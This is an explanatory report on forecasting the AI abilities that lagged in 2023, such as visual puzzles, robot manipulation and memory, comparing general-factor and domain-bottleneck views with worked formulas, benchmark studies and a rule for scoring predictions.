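# Forecasting the abilities in which AI lags: general-factor and domain-bottleneck views of progress, 2023–2026

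## What do the two views say, and which AI abilities lagged in 2023?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Since about 2023, the best systems have been strong on factual knowledge and much of programming and mathematics, but far weaker at some things most people find easy, such as working out the rule behind a simple visual puzzle or moving a cup across an unfamiliar room. Forecasters disagree about how these weak domains will progress. On the general-factor view, one underlying capability drives performance in nearly every domain, so a weak domain catches up as that capability rises. On the domain-bottleneck view, a weak domain stays behind until someone supplies the particular input it lacks, which may be data, a mechanism such as lasting memory, or a body. The two views can lead to very different forecast dates for the same event, and results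 from 2023 to 2026 allow a first test of both.

### Examinations, puzzles and a test apartment

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed it near the 90th percentile on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, the licensing test for lawyers in much of the United States. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored near the 10th. GPT-4's score was a pass, but the reported percentile was probably too high. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July candidates and below the median of qualified attorneys, and found that it did worst on the written parts.

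OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the bar examination. In pretraining, a model of this kind learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it acquires facts and skills that no one teaches it separately. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of material chosen for some purpose. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards some of the model's responses and training makes the rewarded kind more frequent. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 by reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that this hardly changed the examination results, which came mainly from pretraining.

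The same generation of models did badly on puzzles for children. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule) now known as ARC-AGI. Each problem shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, made simplified versions and tried them on visitors to an Amsterdam science museum. On the harder of their two sets, children aged six to eight solved 56% and the average language model solved 12%. The models' average was pulled down by many weak open models, and the GPT models did much better. Still, there were three puzzles out of eight that no model solved.

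Robots were further behind. *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a wheeled robot with one arm could find a named object in a test apartment, pick it up and set it down on another piece of furniture. The baseline control programs succeeded in 20% of attempts, and tidying a room takes many such moves in a row.

### What "lagging" means

For forecasting, a lagging domain is a kind of task on which AI is much weaker, compared with humans, than it is on mathematics, coding or factual knowledge at the same date. A low score alone does not make a domain a lagging one, because people may do badly at the task too, as they do at predicting stock prices.

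A model with large differences of this sort has a "jagged" profile. Ethan Mollick, who recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, meant by it that AI does some work superbly and other work terribly, in a pattern that human intuitions about difficulty do not predict. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea into a measurement. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

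z = (x − μ) / σ

They cut off extreme values, for instance at 3 and −3, and define the model's jaggedness as the spread of its z-scores across tasks. A model that trails people by the same margin on every task has a jaggedness of zero. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on ARC-AGI puzzles. The two scores compare the model with different groups of people. Those who sit the contest are already good at mathematics, so a comparison with ordinary adults would widen the gap.

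Contest mathematics and contest programming were also weak spots in early 2023, and they became the standard of comparison only after they had improved. In OpenAI's table of exam results, GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test but was below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. On one school mathematics contest it scored 30 out of 150, while GPT-3.5 had scored 36.

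Six lagging domains matter most for the dispute. Their levels in 2023 were as follows.

- ARC-AGI puzzles: the best purpose-built programs solved 31% of a hidden test set and language models about 10–12% of the puzzles that researchers tried on them, according to Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, while people in one study solved 84% of a subset.
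- Computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary software through a screen: GPT-4 put out nothing but text, so it could work a web page only if separate software turned its words into clicks.
- Visual perception: when Mitchell and colleagues showed very simple grid puzzles as pictures to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it solved about a quarter of them, against 95% for people.
- Long-term memory: GPT-4 could take in only a limited stretch of text at once and, as OpenAI acknowledged, did not learn from experience.
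- Robot manipulation: 61 teams entered a 2023 contest on a simulated version of the HomeRobot task, and the winner succeeded in 10.8% of trials, as Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues (2024) reported in *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes*.
- Driving: companies had tested self-driving cars on public roads for more than a decade, yet the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel in only a small number of cities, chiefly in the United States and China.

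Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The contest organisers also ran the three best entries in a real apartment, but gave each only three trials. One of the organisers' own baseline programs, which had never succeeded in simulation, succeeded in two of its three trials, so the real-world percentages are almost useless as evidence. Puzzle scores also depend on how the tester words the prompt. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, compared people and GPT-4 on an easier family of grid puzzles, where people solved 91% and GPT-4 at best 25%. Mitchell and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 33% by giving it fuller instructions and one solved example, so the original prompt accounted for only a small part of the gap.

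The six are also not independent of one another. GPT-4 solved about two thirds of the very simple puzzles when the grids were given as numbers, so most of GPT-4V's trouble with the pictures came from perceiving them. A robot that cannot tell a table from a counter will also fail, even if it grips well. The robot contest's organisers named perception as the main bottleneck, and the entrants spent much of their time working around object detectors that misidentified furniture with high confidence.

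### The two views at their strongest

The case for the general-factor view starts from that examination table. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of about thirty examinations, in subjects as different as law, biology and wine, and OpenAI had not trained it for any of them. One would expect this pattern if a capability common to all the subjects had grown. On this view, a domain lags because it demands more of the common capability than models yet have, so nobody needs to diagnose a problem specific to that domain. Human ability, meanwhile, hardly changes. Mollick attributes this argument to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects the growth of AI ability to outpace its unevenness. Pueyo's claim is that AI will catch up with people even if its abilities stay uneven. AI may remain worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics and still run one better than any human does.

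Exam scores could rise together without any common capability, because exams cover subjects that people have written a great deal about, and pretraining may have taken in more and better text on each. The domain-bottleneck view holds that pretraining teaches models little beyond what is in the data. More training of the same kind would therefore not teach them how a slipping cup feels or what a particular user asked for last month. Mollick takes this position on memory. He notes that language models do not retain new tasks permanently, and cites an attempt to map AI abilities that found very little improvement in memory while reading, mathematics and general knowledge improved fast. Mitchell and colleagues came close to this view on abstraction. They concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably form abstract concepts in settings unlike its training data, though they left open that other prompts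 might help.

The two views differ on what happens when a developer builds a better general model and adds nothing aimed at the lagging domain. The general-factor view implies that the lagging score rises anyway, and the domain-bottleneck view implies that it barely moves. Developers seldom run this experiment so cleanly, and real cases tend to fit both views. In the study of children's puzzles, a model called Platypus2 did as well as GPT-4 on the harder set. Its developers had taken Llama 2, an open model that did too badly to be counted, and fine-tuned it on logic problems that included no ARC-AGI puzzles. The fine-tuning supplied something Llama 2 had lacked, as the bottleneck view requires. But the fine-tuning was practice in reasoning, and the gain carried over to a kind of problem outside the training set, as the general-factor view would predict.

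Few researchers hold either view in its pure form. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then at the research institute Epoch AI, treats performance as the joint product of computing power, data and algorithms, so enough data can make up for algorithms that are worse than the brain's. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for a single weak component that holds back the rest of a system. AI companies concentrate on such a component once they notice it, as he thinks they did with mathematics, and fixing it improves performance on a whole group of tasks at once. This account attributes stalled progress to bottlenecks, but it also predicts sudden, broad advances that a forecaster could easily mistake for the effect of a general factor.

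### Moravec's paradox and the case against it

The bottleneck view has a precursor in robotics known as Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Seeing and walking are hard, he argued, but feel effortless because the sensory and motor parts of the brain have evolved over a very long time. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it feels hard only because people are not yet good at it.

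Moravec did not expect the lag to last. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines, and he expected hardware fit for humanlike robots in the 2020s. His adviser John McCarthy disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and several theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec therefore gave the bottleneck view its best-known example while himself expecting progress to come from one general input, computing power, though he added in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) that unconscious skill also needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

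In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). His first complaint is that nobody has tested the claim. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate each for difficulty to people and to machines, and plot one against the other. Researchers have instead looked at the tasks that interest them. They ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving out these two groups produces a negative correlation among the remaining tasks, whether or not one exists among tasks at large. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the milder claim that human and machine difficulty are badly aligned but not necessarily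 opposite.

Narayanan also disputes the forecasts that people draw from the paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of it until deep learning on graphics processors produced a leap in object recognition around 2012, and he sees no reason why robotics could not make a similar leap. He also thinks reasoning has been easy for machines only in closed worlds such as chess. In law or medicine, progress in reasoning may stall because machines lack quick, accurate feedback on which arguments are good, or because medical knowledge itself is limited. These arguments don't support the general-factor view, since Narayanan doubts that reasoning is one general skill and the obstacles he lists are bottlenecks of another kind.

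Defenders of Moravec's paradox can fairly answer some of these criticisms. The leap in computer vision depended on faster processors, roughly as Moravec's account of hardware would predict, and it left vision unsolved, as GPT-4V's results on simple pictures showed eleven years later. The criticism that the paradox predicts nothing is weaker against Erdil's version, which includes a mechanism and a proxy that others could measure. He argues that evolution gave humans highly efficient methods for learning skills that are both old and important for survival, and that people now differ little in those skills. AI should therefore master a task sooner when the gap between the typical person and the best, given equal training time, is wider. On this basis, he expects AI to master mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Narayanan's point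 about selection has less force here because Erdil ranks occupations, which exist whether or not AI researchers find them interesting.

The order is still weaker evidence than it looks. Erdil calls his picture speculative and says the proxy does not always work. He published it in December 2024, when language models already wrote useful code, so the first half was fairly easy to predict. *On Jaggedness* (2026) points to old and useful human skills, such as recognising faces and reading social situations, on which AI has steadily matched or overtaken people.

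Narayanan's selection problem also applies to the six domains above. They were chosen because machines did badly at them in 2023, so they have more room to improve than to decline, whatever the cause. A later improvement in one of them therefore favours the general-factor view only if nobody had supplied the missing input in the meantime.

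## How does each view turn into a forecast with dates?

The general-factor view yields dates more easily than its rival, because it needs only one number for each AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate that number to a test score as follows:

expected score = logistic(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, on the same scale. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope a sets how quickly the score climbs as capability passes difficulty. The expected score is 73% when a × (C − D) is 1, and 88% when it is 2. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope.

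In the formula, a lagging domain is one with a high D, whatever the subject of the test. Models will reach every score on it that they reached on an easier test, but later. Suppose, for illustration, that the best models gain 15 points a year on some capability index, and that a lagging test is 20 points harder than a mathematics test with the same slope. Models will then match today's mathematics score on the lagging test once C has risen by 20 points, which takes 20 / 15 years, or 16 months.

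The figure of 15 points is close to the recent yearly rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from about forty benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so the 20 points in the example equal the difference between those two models. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

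The change of pace greatly affects the dates. The same calculation made early in 2024, at 8 points a year, would have given a delay of 30 months. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A general-factor forecast can therefore be wrong about the date even when it is right about the cause.

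If the tests have different slopes, the delay depends on the score in question. With a slope of 0.2 per point for the mathematics test and 0.1 for the lagging one, the delay is still 16 months at a score of 50%, but about 25 months at 90%. D is also hard to estimate for the tests that lag, because when every model scores near zero, the results show that a test is hard but give little information about how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and overestimating D makes the forecast date too late.

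Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a forecast this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They extended the trend in models' Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between two models' answers, and fitted an S-curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. On past results, the method's typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points, against 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. For January 2026 they forecast a score of 54% or 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations and manages its memory and tools during a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33% in their simple harness and 62% in the best public one, so a forecast has to specify the harness to give a definite date. Coding was also already a strong domain, so success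 there would be weak evidence about lagging ones.

### When a domain needs an input of its own

On the domain-bottleneck view, C does not settle the score alone. Let I stand for the domain's own input, such as recordings of robots handling objects, expressed in the same points. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

effective capability = w × C + (1 − w) × I

Suppose again that the domain is 20 points short and that C rises 15 points a year, while I rises 3. If the domain depends wholly on its own input (w = 0), the delay is 20 / 3, or 6.7 years. With equal weights (w = 0.5), effective capability rises 9 points a year and the delay is 2.2 years. With w = 1, the delay is 16 months, as before. Two forecasters who agree on both trends can therefore differ by more than five years if they disagree about w.

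A weighted average is a compensatory model, in which strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. The term comes from psychometrics, where *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) gives the standard form: add up the test-taker's skills, each with its own weight, and put the sum through the logistic function. A non-compensatory model instead gives each skill its own chance of being good enough and multiplies the chances:

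probability of success = logistic(C − D₁) × logistic(I − D₂)

D₁ and D₂ are the task's demands on the two inputs. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so the weakest input limits the success rate. If a robot's general understanding is enough for a task 99% of the time and its grip is enough 10% of the time, the non-compensatory model gives it a success rate just under 10%. A compensatory model that adds the same two abilities before applying the logistic function gives 92%.

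The choice of model also changes what a forecaster has to estimate. If both inputs in the example are 20 points short and neither can replace the other, general capability is sufficient after 16 months, but the domain's own input takes 6.7 years. The forecast date is therefore 6.7 years away, and faster general progress would not bring it forward. The forecaster has to estimate when someone will record the data, invent the mechanism or build the body. These inputs may not grow by a steady 3 points a year, because a company that buys a fleet of robots may add several years' worth of data at once. A bottleneck forecast is therefore often conditional, with little progress expected until a named event and a jump after it.

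Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much a single system's overall score depends on the averaging rule. Fourati took ten published domain scores for GPT-5, from general knowledge to long-term memory, and averaged them in several ways. The arithmetic mean, which lets high scores offset low ones, is 58%. The geometric mean is 16% and the harmonic mean 0%, because GPT-5 scored zero at storing new long-term memories. The 16% is partly an artefact of replacing that zero with one millionth, which Fourati did because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. A floor of 1% would have given about 40%. None of these averages measures how the ten abilities combine in an actual task.

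Past scores may not reveal it either. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the two kinds of model gave very similar estimates of people's skills, and *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models* found the two indistinguishable on its data. The models disagree most about test-takers who are strong in one skill and weak in another, and few such people take the test if skills usually rise together.

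AI models are more uneven, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could distinguish the two kinds in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave eleven open models 1,040 planning problems of eight types, under three conditions that allowed different amounts of reasoning, and tested how well rival statistical models predicted answers held out of the fitting. Adding a second ability that could offset the first barely reduced the prediction error, from 0.357 to 0.353. The error fell further, to 0.325, when the statistical model assumed that a problem required both abilities.

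Larger models and longer reasoning improved one of these abilities, which concerns single actions and their immediate results. The other, working out which situations are reachable at all, barely changed. A bottleneck would produce this pattern, here within a skill that most people would count as one domain. But the largest models tested had only 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the strongest systems are thought to have, so the second ability may still improve with scale.

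### Why catching up can look sudden

Many tasks on which AI lags are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the attempt. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.8^10 of the time, or about 11%. At 95% per step the task succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who counts only finished tasks therefore sees the success rate rise from 11% to 90%, although each step improved by only 19 percentage points.

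*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the length of task a system can complete from its accuracy on each step. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that the system completes with probability s is about ln(s) / ln(p). For an even chance of success, 99% accuracy allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

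The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never repairs a mistake, but neither assumption holds for real models. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. Without written reasoning, the best open model in the main experiment was almost perfectly accurate on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 steps, partly because errors already in the transcript made further errors more likely. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

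Requiring greater reliability also delays the forecast date. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but both doubled about every 205 days. At that pace, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length roughly 14 to 18 months after they reach 50%.

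It is harder to forecast when AI will reach higher standards of reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an AI agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. Under that assumption, if time horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the time-horizon data cannot establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. The four-year estimate therefore depends on an assumption that Ord has abandoned.

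A low score on a long task can also come from one missing skill. Suppose nine of the ten steps succeed 99% of the time, and the tenth, which needs the missing skill, succeeds 10% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 9% of the time, almost the same as for the system with 80% on every step. Raising the nine good steps to 99.9% lifts the total only to 10%. Because the two systems have similar scores on the whole task, only a record of the separate steps would show that the system with 80% on every step is close to a breakthrough and the other is stuck.

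### Three routes to catching up

The most direct way to make a forecast is to assume a shared ability, as in the one-factor formula, so that scores in the lagging domain rise at the same pace as scores elsewhere, measured in capability points.

Thresholds in multi-step tasks can hide the same process. AI becomes steadily more reliable at each step, but it rarely finishes the whole task until it is very reliable at all of them. A forecaster who extends the trend in finished tasks will probably expect success too late, and one who sees the sudden rise may wrongly infer that it came from adding something that had been missing. This explanation fits the general-factor view only if no step has its own bottleneck.

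General AI could also do the domain's research, for instance by writing a better simulator or designing a new training method for robots. The bottleneck view would still be right about the cause of the lag, but the supply of the missing input would now depend on general capability, so the dates may be closer to those of the general-factor view. In the example where the domain depends wholly on its own input, that input rises by 6 points in two years at 3 points a year. If general AI then raises its growth to 15 points a year, the remaining 14 points take 11 months, and the total delay falls from 6.7 years to 2.9. Research that relies on physical trials might speed up much less, since a robot still needs time to carry out each trial.

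### Observations that tell the views apart

| What to observe | General-factor view | Domain-bottleneck view |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability points | Lagging and leading domains rise at equal rates, so the lag in months stays the same | The lagging domain rises more slowly, so the lag grows |
| When gains arrive | With a new general model, even if nobody has added domain data | With new domain data, a new mechanism or new hardware, even on an old model |
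| Unfamiliar tests | Gains carry over to new puzzles, objects and places | Gains shrink as the test moves away from what developers supplied |

Raw percentages make growth rates easy to misread. On tests with equal slopes, a rise from 2% to 5% reflects slightly more progress in capability than a rise from 50% to 70%. Epoch AI avoids this problem for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity by publishing a separate index for each on the general scale. In its example, a model has 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall. At 15 points a year, its mathematics is four months ahead. A domain's lead or lag, measured this way, would support the general-factor view if it stayed the same for several years.

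The best experiment on the timing of gains would compare an old and a new general model, each with and without the domain's data. In a compensatory mixture, where strength in one factor can make up for weakness in the other, the new model and the data would each help on their own.

Even unfamiliar tests may not decide between the two views. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar but not identical puzzles, success on the new ones does not show that general capability was enough. Failure is also ambiguous, because a new test may have a higher D.

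Repeated runs of the same task provide further evidence, because random slips should make a model succeed on some runs and fail on others, whereas a missing skill should make it fail every time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Random slips are therefore unlikely to explain all the failures. But a model would also fail every run of a task that is simply too hard, and runs launched together may share a technical fault, so the figure does not by itself prove a domain bottleneck.

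### A rule for scoring predictions

Supporters of either view can explain any result if they wait until afterwards to decide what counts as general progress or a missing ingredient. Suppose a company trains a model on a million artificial grid puzzles, and the model then solves ARC-AGI. A supporter of the general-factor view can call this general progress, because companies use the same training method for code. A supporter of the bottleneck view can answer that the puzzles were the missing ingredient. Without the puzzles, the second supporter could have credited something else, since every new model contains something new. If the model had failed, the first supporter could have said that capability was still too low, and the second that the company had added the wrong ingredient.

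A fair rule has to fix the labels before the result is known. A prediction should count only if the forecaster recorded in advance the test, the score, the date and the permitted harness. To earn credit for explaining the cause, the forecaster must also have named the input that the domain supposedly needs, or claimed that it needs none. Data, hardware or a mechanism that developers made for the lagging domain counts as domain-specific. A method counts as general if developers used it without material from that domain and it raised scores in other domains too. The score then follows from what happened:

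- If models reach the score on time and nobody has supplied the named input, the general-factor prediction succeeds and the bottleneck prediction fails.
- If models reach the score only after someone supplies the named input, the bottleneck prediction succeeds. A general-factor forecaster may still get credit for the date, but not for the cause.
- If general capability reaches the forecast level without the named input and the score stays low, the general-factor prediction fails.
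- If someone supplies the named input in the promised amount and the score still stays low at the deadline, the bottleneck prediction fails.

If a prediction fails, neither side may save it by adding a second missing ingredient or raising the estimate of D. The revised claim counts as a new prediction and needs a new date.

Sometimes it will remain unclear what caused an advance. It may combine a better general model with new domain data, and then only a comparison with one of them removed can show which mattered. Companies also often keep their training data secret. In both situations, it is fair to score the forecast's date and leave the cause open. Older forecasts that gave a date without a mechanism can be scored the same way. A forecast that named a mechanism without a date can still be wrong if models succeed without that mechanism, but it can't be scored on timing.

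Errors about the general trend should be separated from errors about the lagging domain. The forecaster who estimated a 20-point gap in early 2024 and assumed growth of 8 points a year predicted a 30-month delay. If capability instead rose 15 points a year and the score arrived after 16 months, the date was wrong but the gap estimate was exactly right. Recalculating the delay with the actual growth rate shows whether the mistake was in the assumed pace of AI progress or in the claim about the lagging domain.

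## Do AI benchmark scores share one general factor?

A forecast that uses one capability number per model makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern known as the positive manifold. He attributed it to a single general factor, g. Researchers have since repeatedly found that language models' benchmark scores also correlate positively. The correlations vary in strength from study to study. Researchers still disagree about what causes them, and a forecast for a lagging domain depends mostly on that cause.

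### How to look for a common factor

The usual way to test for a general factor is principal component analysis. The analyst starts with a table in which each row is a model and each column a benchmark, and puts the columns on one scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The first component is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase that variation without limit. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If scores on every benchmark depended on one ability, the first component would be large, its weights would all be positive, and the later components would look like noise.

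Analysts report the first component's share of the total variance. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

An average correlation of 0.5 therefore gives a share of 55% with ten benchmarks and 63% with four. Even with no correlation, four benchmarks give 25%. The share is mostly the average correlation in another form, and it is higher with fewer benchmarks.

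Analysts use parallel analysis to rule out chance. They shuffle the scores within each column of the table, which destroys any connection between the benchmarks, and recalculate the components, repeating this thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled tables.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor, and the factor's share of the variance is the average squared loading. The two methods count variance differently, so a share of 66% from one is not strictly comparable with a share of 75% from the other.

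### Studies of many models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The sample came from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, after near-duplicates were removed. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on different mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

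Some of this difference comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, which makes them almost the same test. Long tests also measure more precisely, and models do not get tired. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. But the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which are also similar to one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the models' scores still seem unusually closely linked.

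Ilić and Gignac nevertheless called their factor "artificial general ability", a vaguer term, rather than general intelligence. Their battery had no test of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and they expected true general intelligence to appear in spatial as well as verbal tasks. They also thought the models might be showing achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training, whereas a test of intelligence requires problems that are new to the test-taker. Both reservations matter for the domains in which AI lags, because perception and memory were among its weak spots in 2023 and ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be new.

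A later study used harder tests and found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, programming and long command-line tasks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and the benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94.

They also gave ten models three tests from clinical psychology. Combined scores on these correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as the general-factor view would predict. One of the three tests was a set of picture puzzles in which the solver chooses the figure that completes a pattern. Scores on this test correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles. Visual abstraction may therefore be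 partly a separate ability, but the evidence is weak. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Only six models had an ARC-AGI-2 score, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was well ahead of the other five on both tests.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample, more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, to compare rival explanations of the correlations. It fitted six structures to the models' answers and checked how well each predicted withheld answers. The best had one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, with an average error of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general factor alone gave 0.23, and separate factors alone gave 0.22. The general factor therefore added little to the prediction of individual answers, but separate factors alone cannot explain why benchmarks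 correlate with one another. Each benchmark seems to measure both something it shares with the others and something specific to it.

The number of models in such a sample overstates the amount of evidence. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If one base model is good at everything, a hundred models derived from it will be too, and they will look like a hundred separate confirmations of a general factor.

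### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

The ECI assumes a general factor. Epoch AI takes each model's best score on each benchmark and fits the logistic formula to these scores, using one capability number per model and one difficulty and one slope per benchmark. No model has to take every test. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that shares some with each of them.

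This procedure would produce a number for every model even if no general factor existed, so the index is not evidence for one. A close match between predicted and actual scores would be evidence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay by Greg Burnham, reports a very good match across thirty-nine benchmarks.

Epoch AI also compared the benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations, which consider only the order in which two tests place the models. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. (Epoch AI's description of the method swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake.) If mathematics and coding were separate skills, the first figure should be far below the second. The index itself had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks. Epoch AI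 computes the index from those benchmarks, so a high median is expected, and the lowest correlation, 0.46, is more interesting.

Burnham then ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The second was only borderline significant. Tests of office work and computer use had positive weights on it, while tests of video understanding, simple visual physics and the hardest mathematics had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

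Computer use and visual perception were both lagging domains in 2023, and they have opposite signs on this second component. Among models of equal general capability, those that were better at operating a computer tended to be worse at interpreting what they saw. A single capability score would therefore be a poor guide to which of the two would catch up first in a particular company's models. Burnham does not put much weight on the component. The pattern may also look tidier than it is, because many scores were missing and he filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models.

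### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of the models had scores on the same five benchmarks, and a single component explained 90% of the variance in those scores. He then divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics and coding.

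| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Share exceeded by 5% of shuffled tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | too few models |

Krakauer argues that all skills improved together in 2023 because every company used the same method of training larger models on more data. Later, some companies trained models to reason at length, some specialised in code, and some relied on outside tools.

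The explanation is plausible, but the 64% figure barely supports it. Four models can differ in only three independent directions, and even if their scores on four tests were random, the first component would explain at least half of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test the result for this period. The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is between a sample of eight models and a sample of seven. A separate test found a significant break in early 2024, though he warns that the test may not separate a change in structure from the general upward trend. No second component passed parallel analysis in any sample large enough to test.

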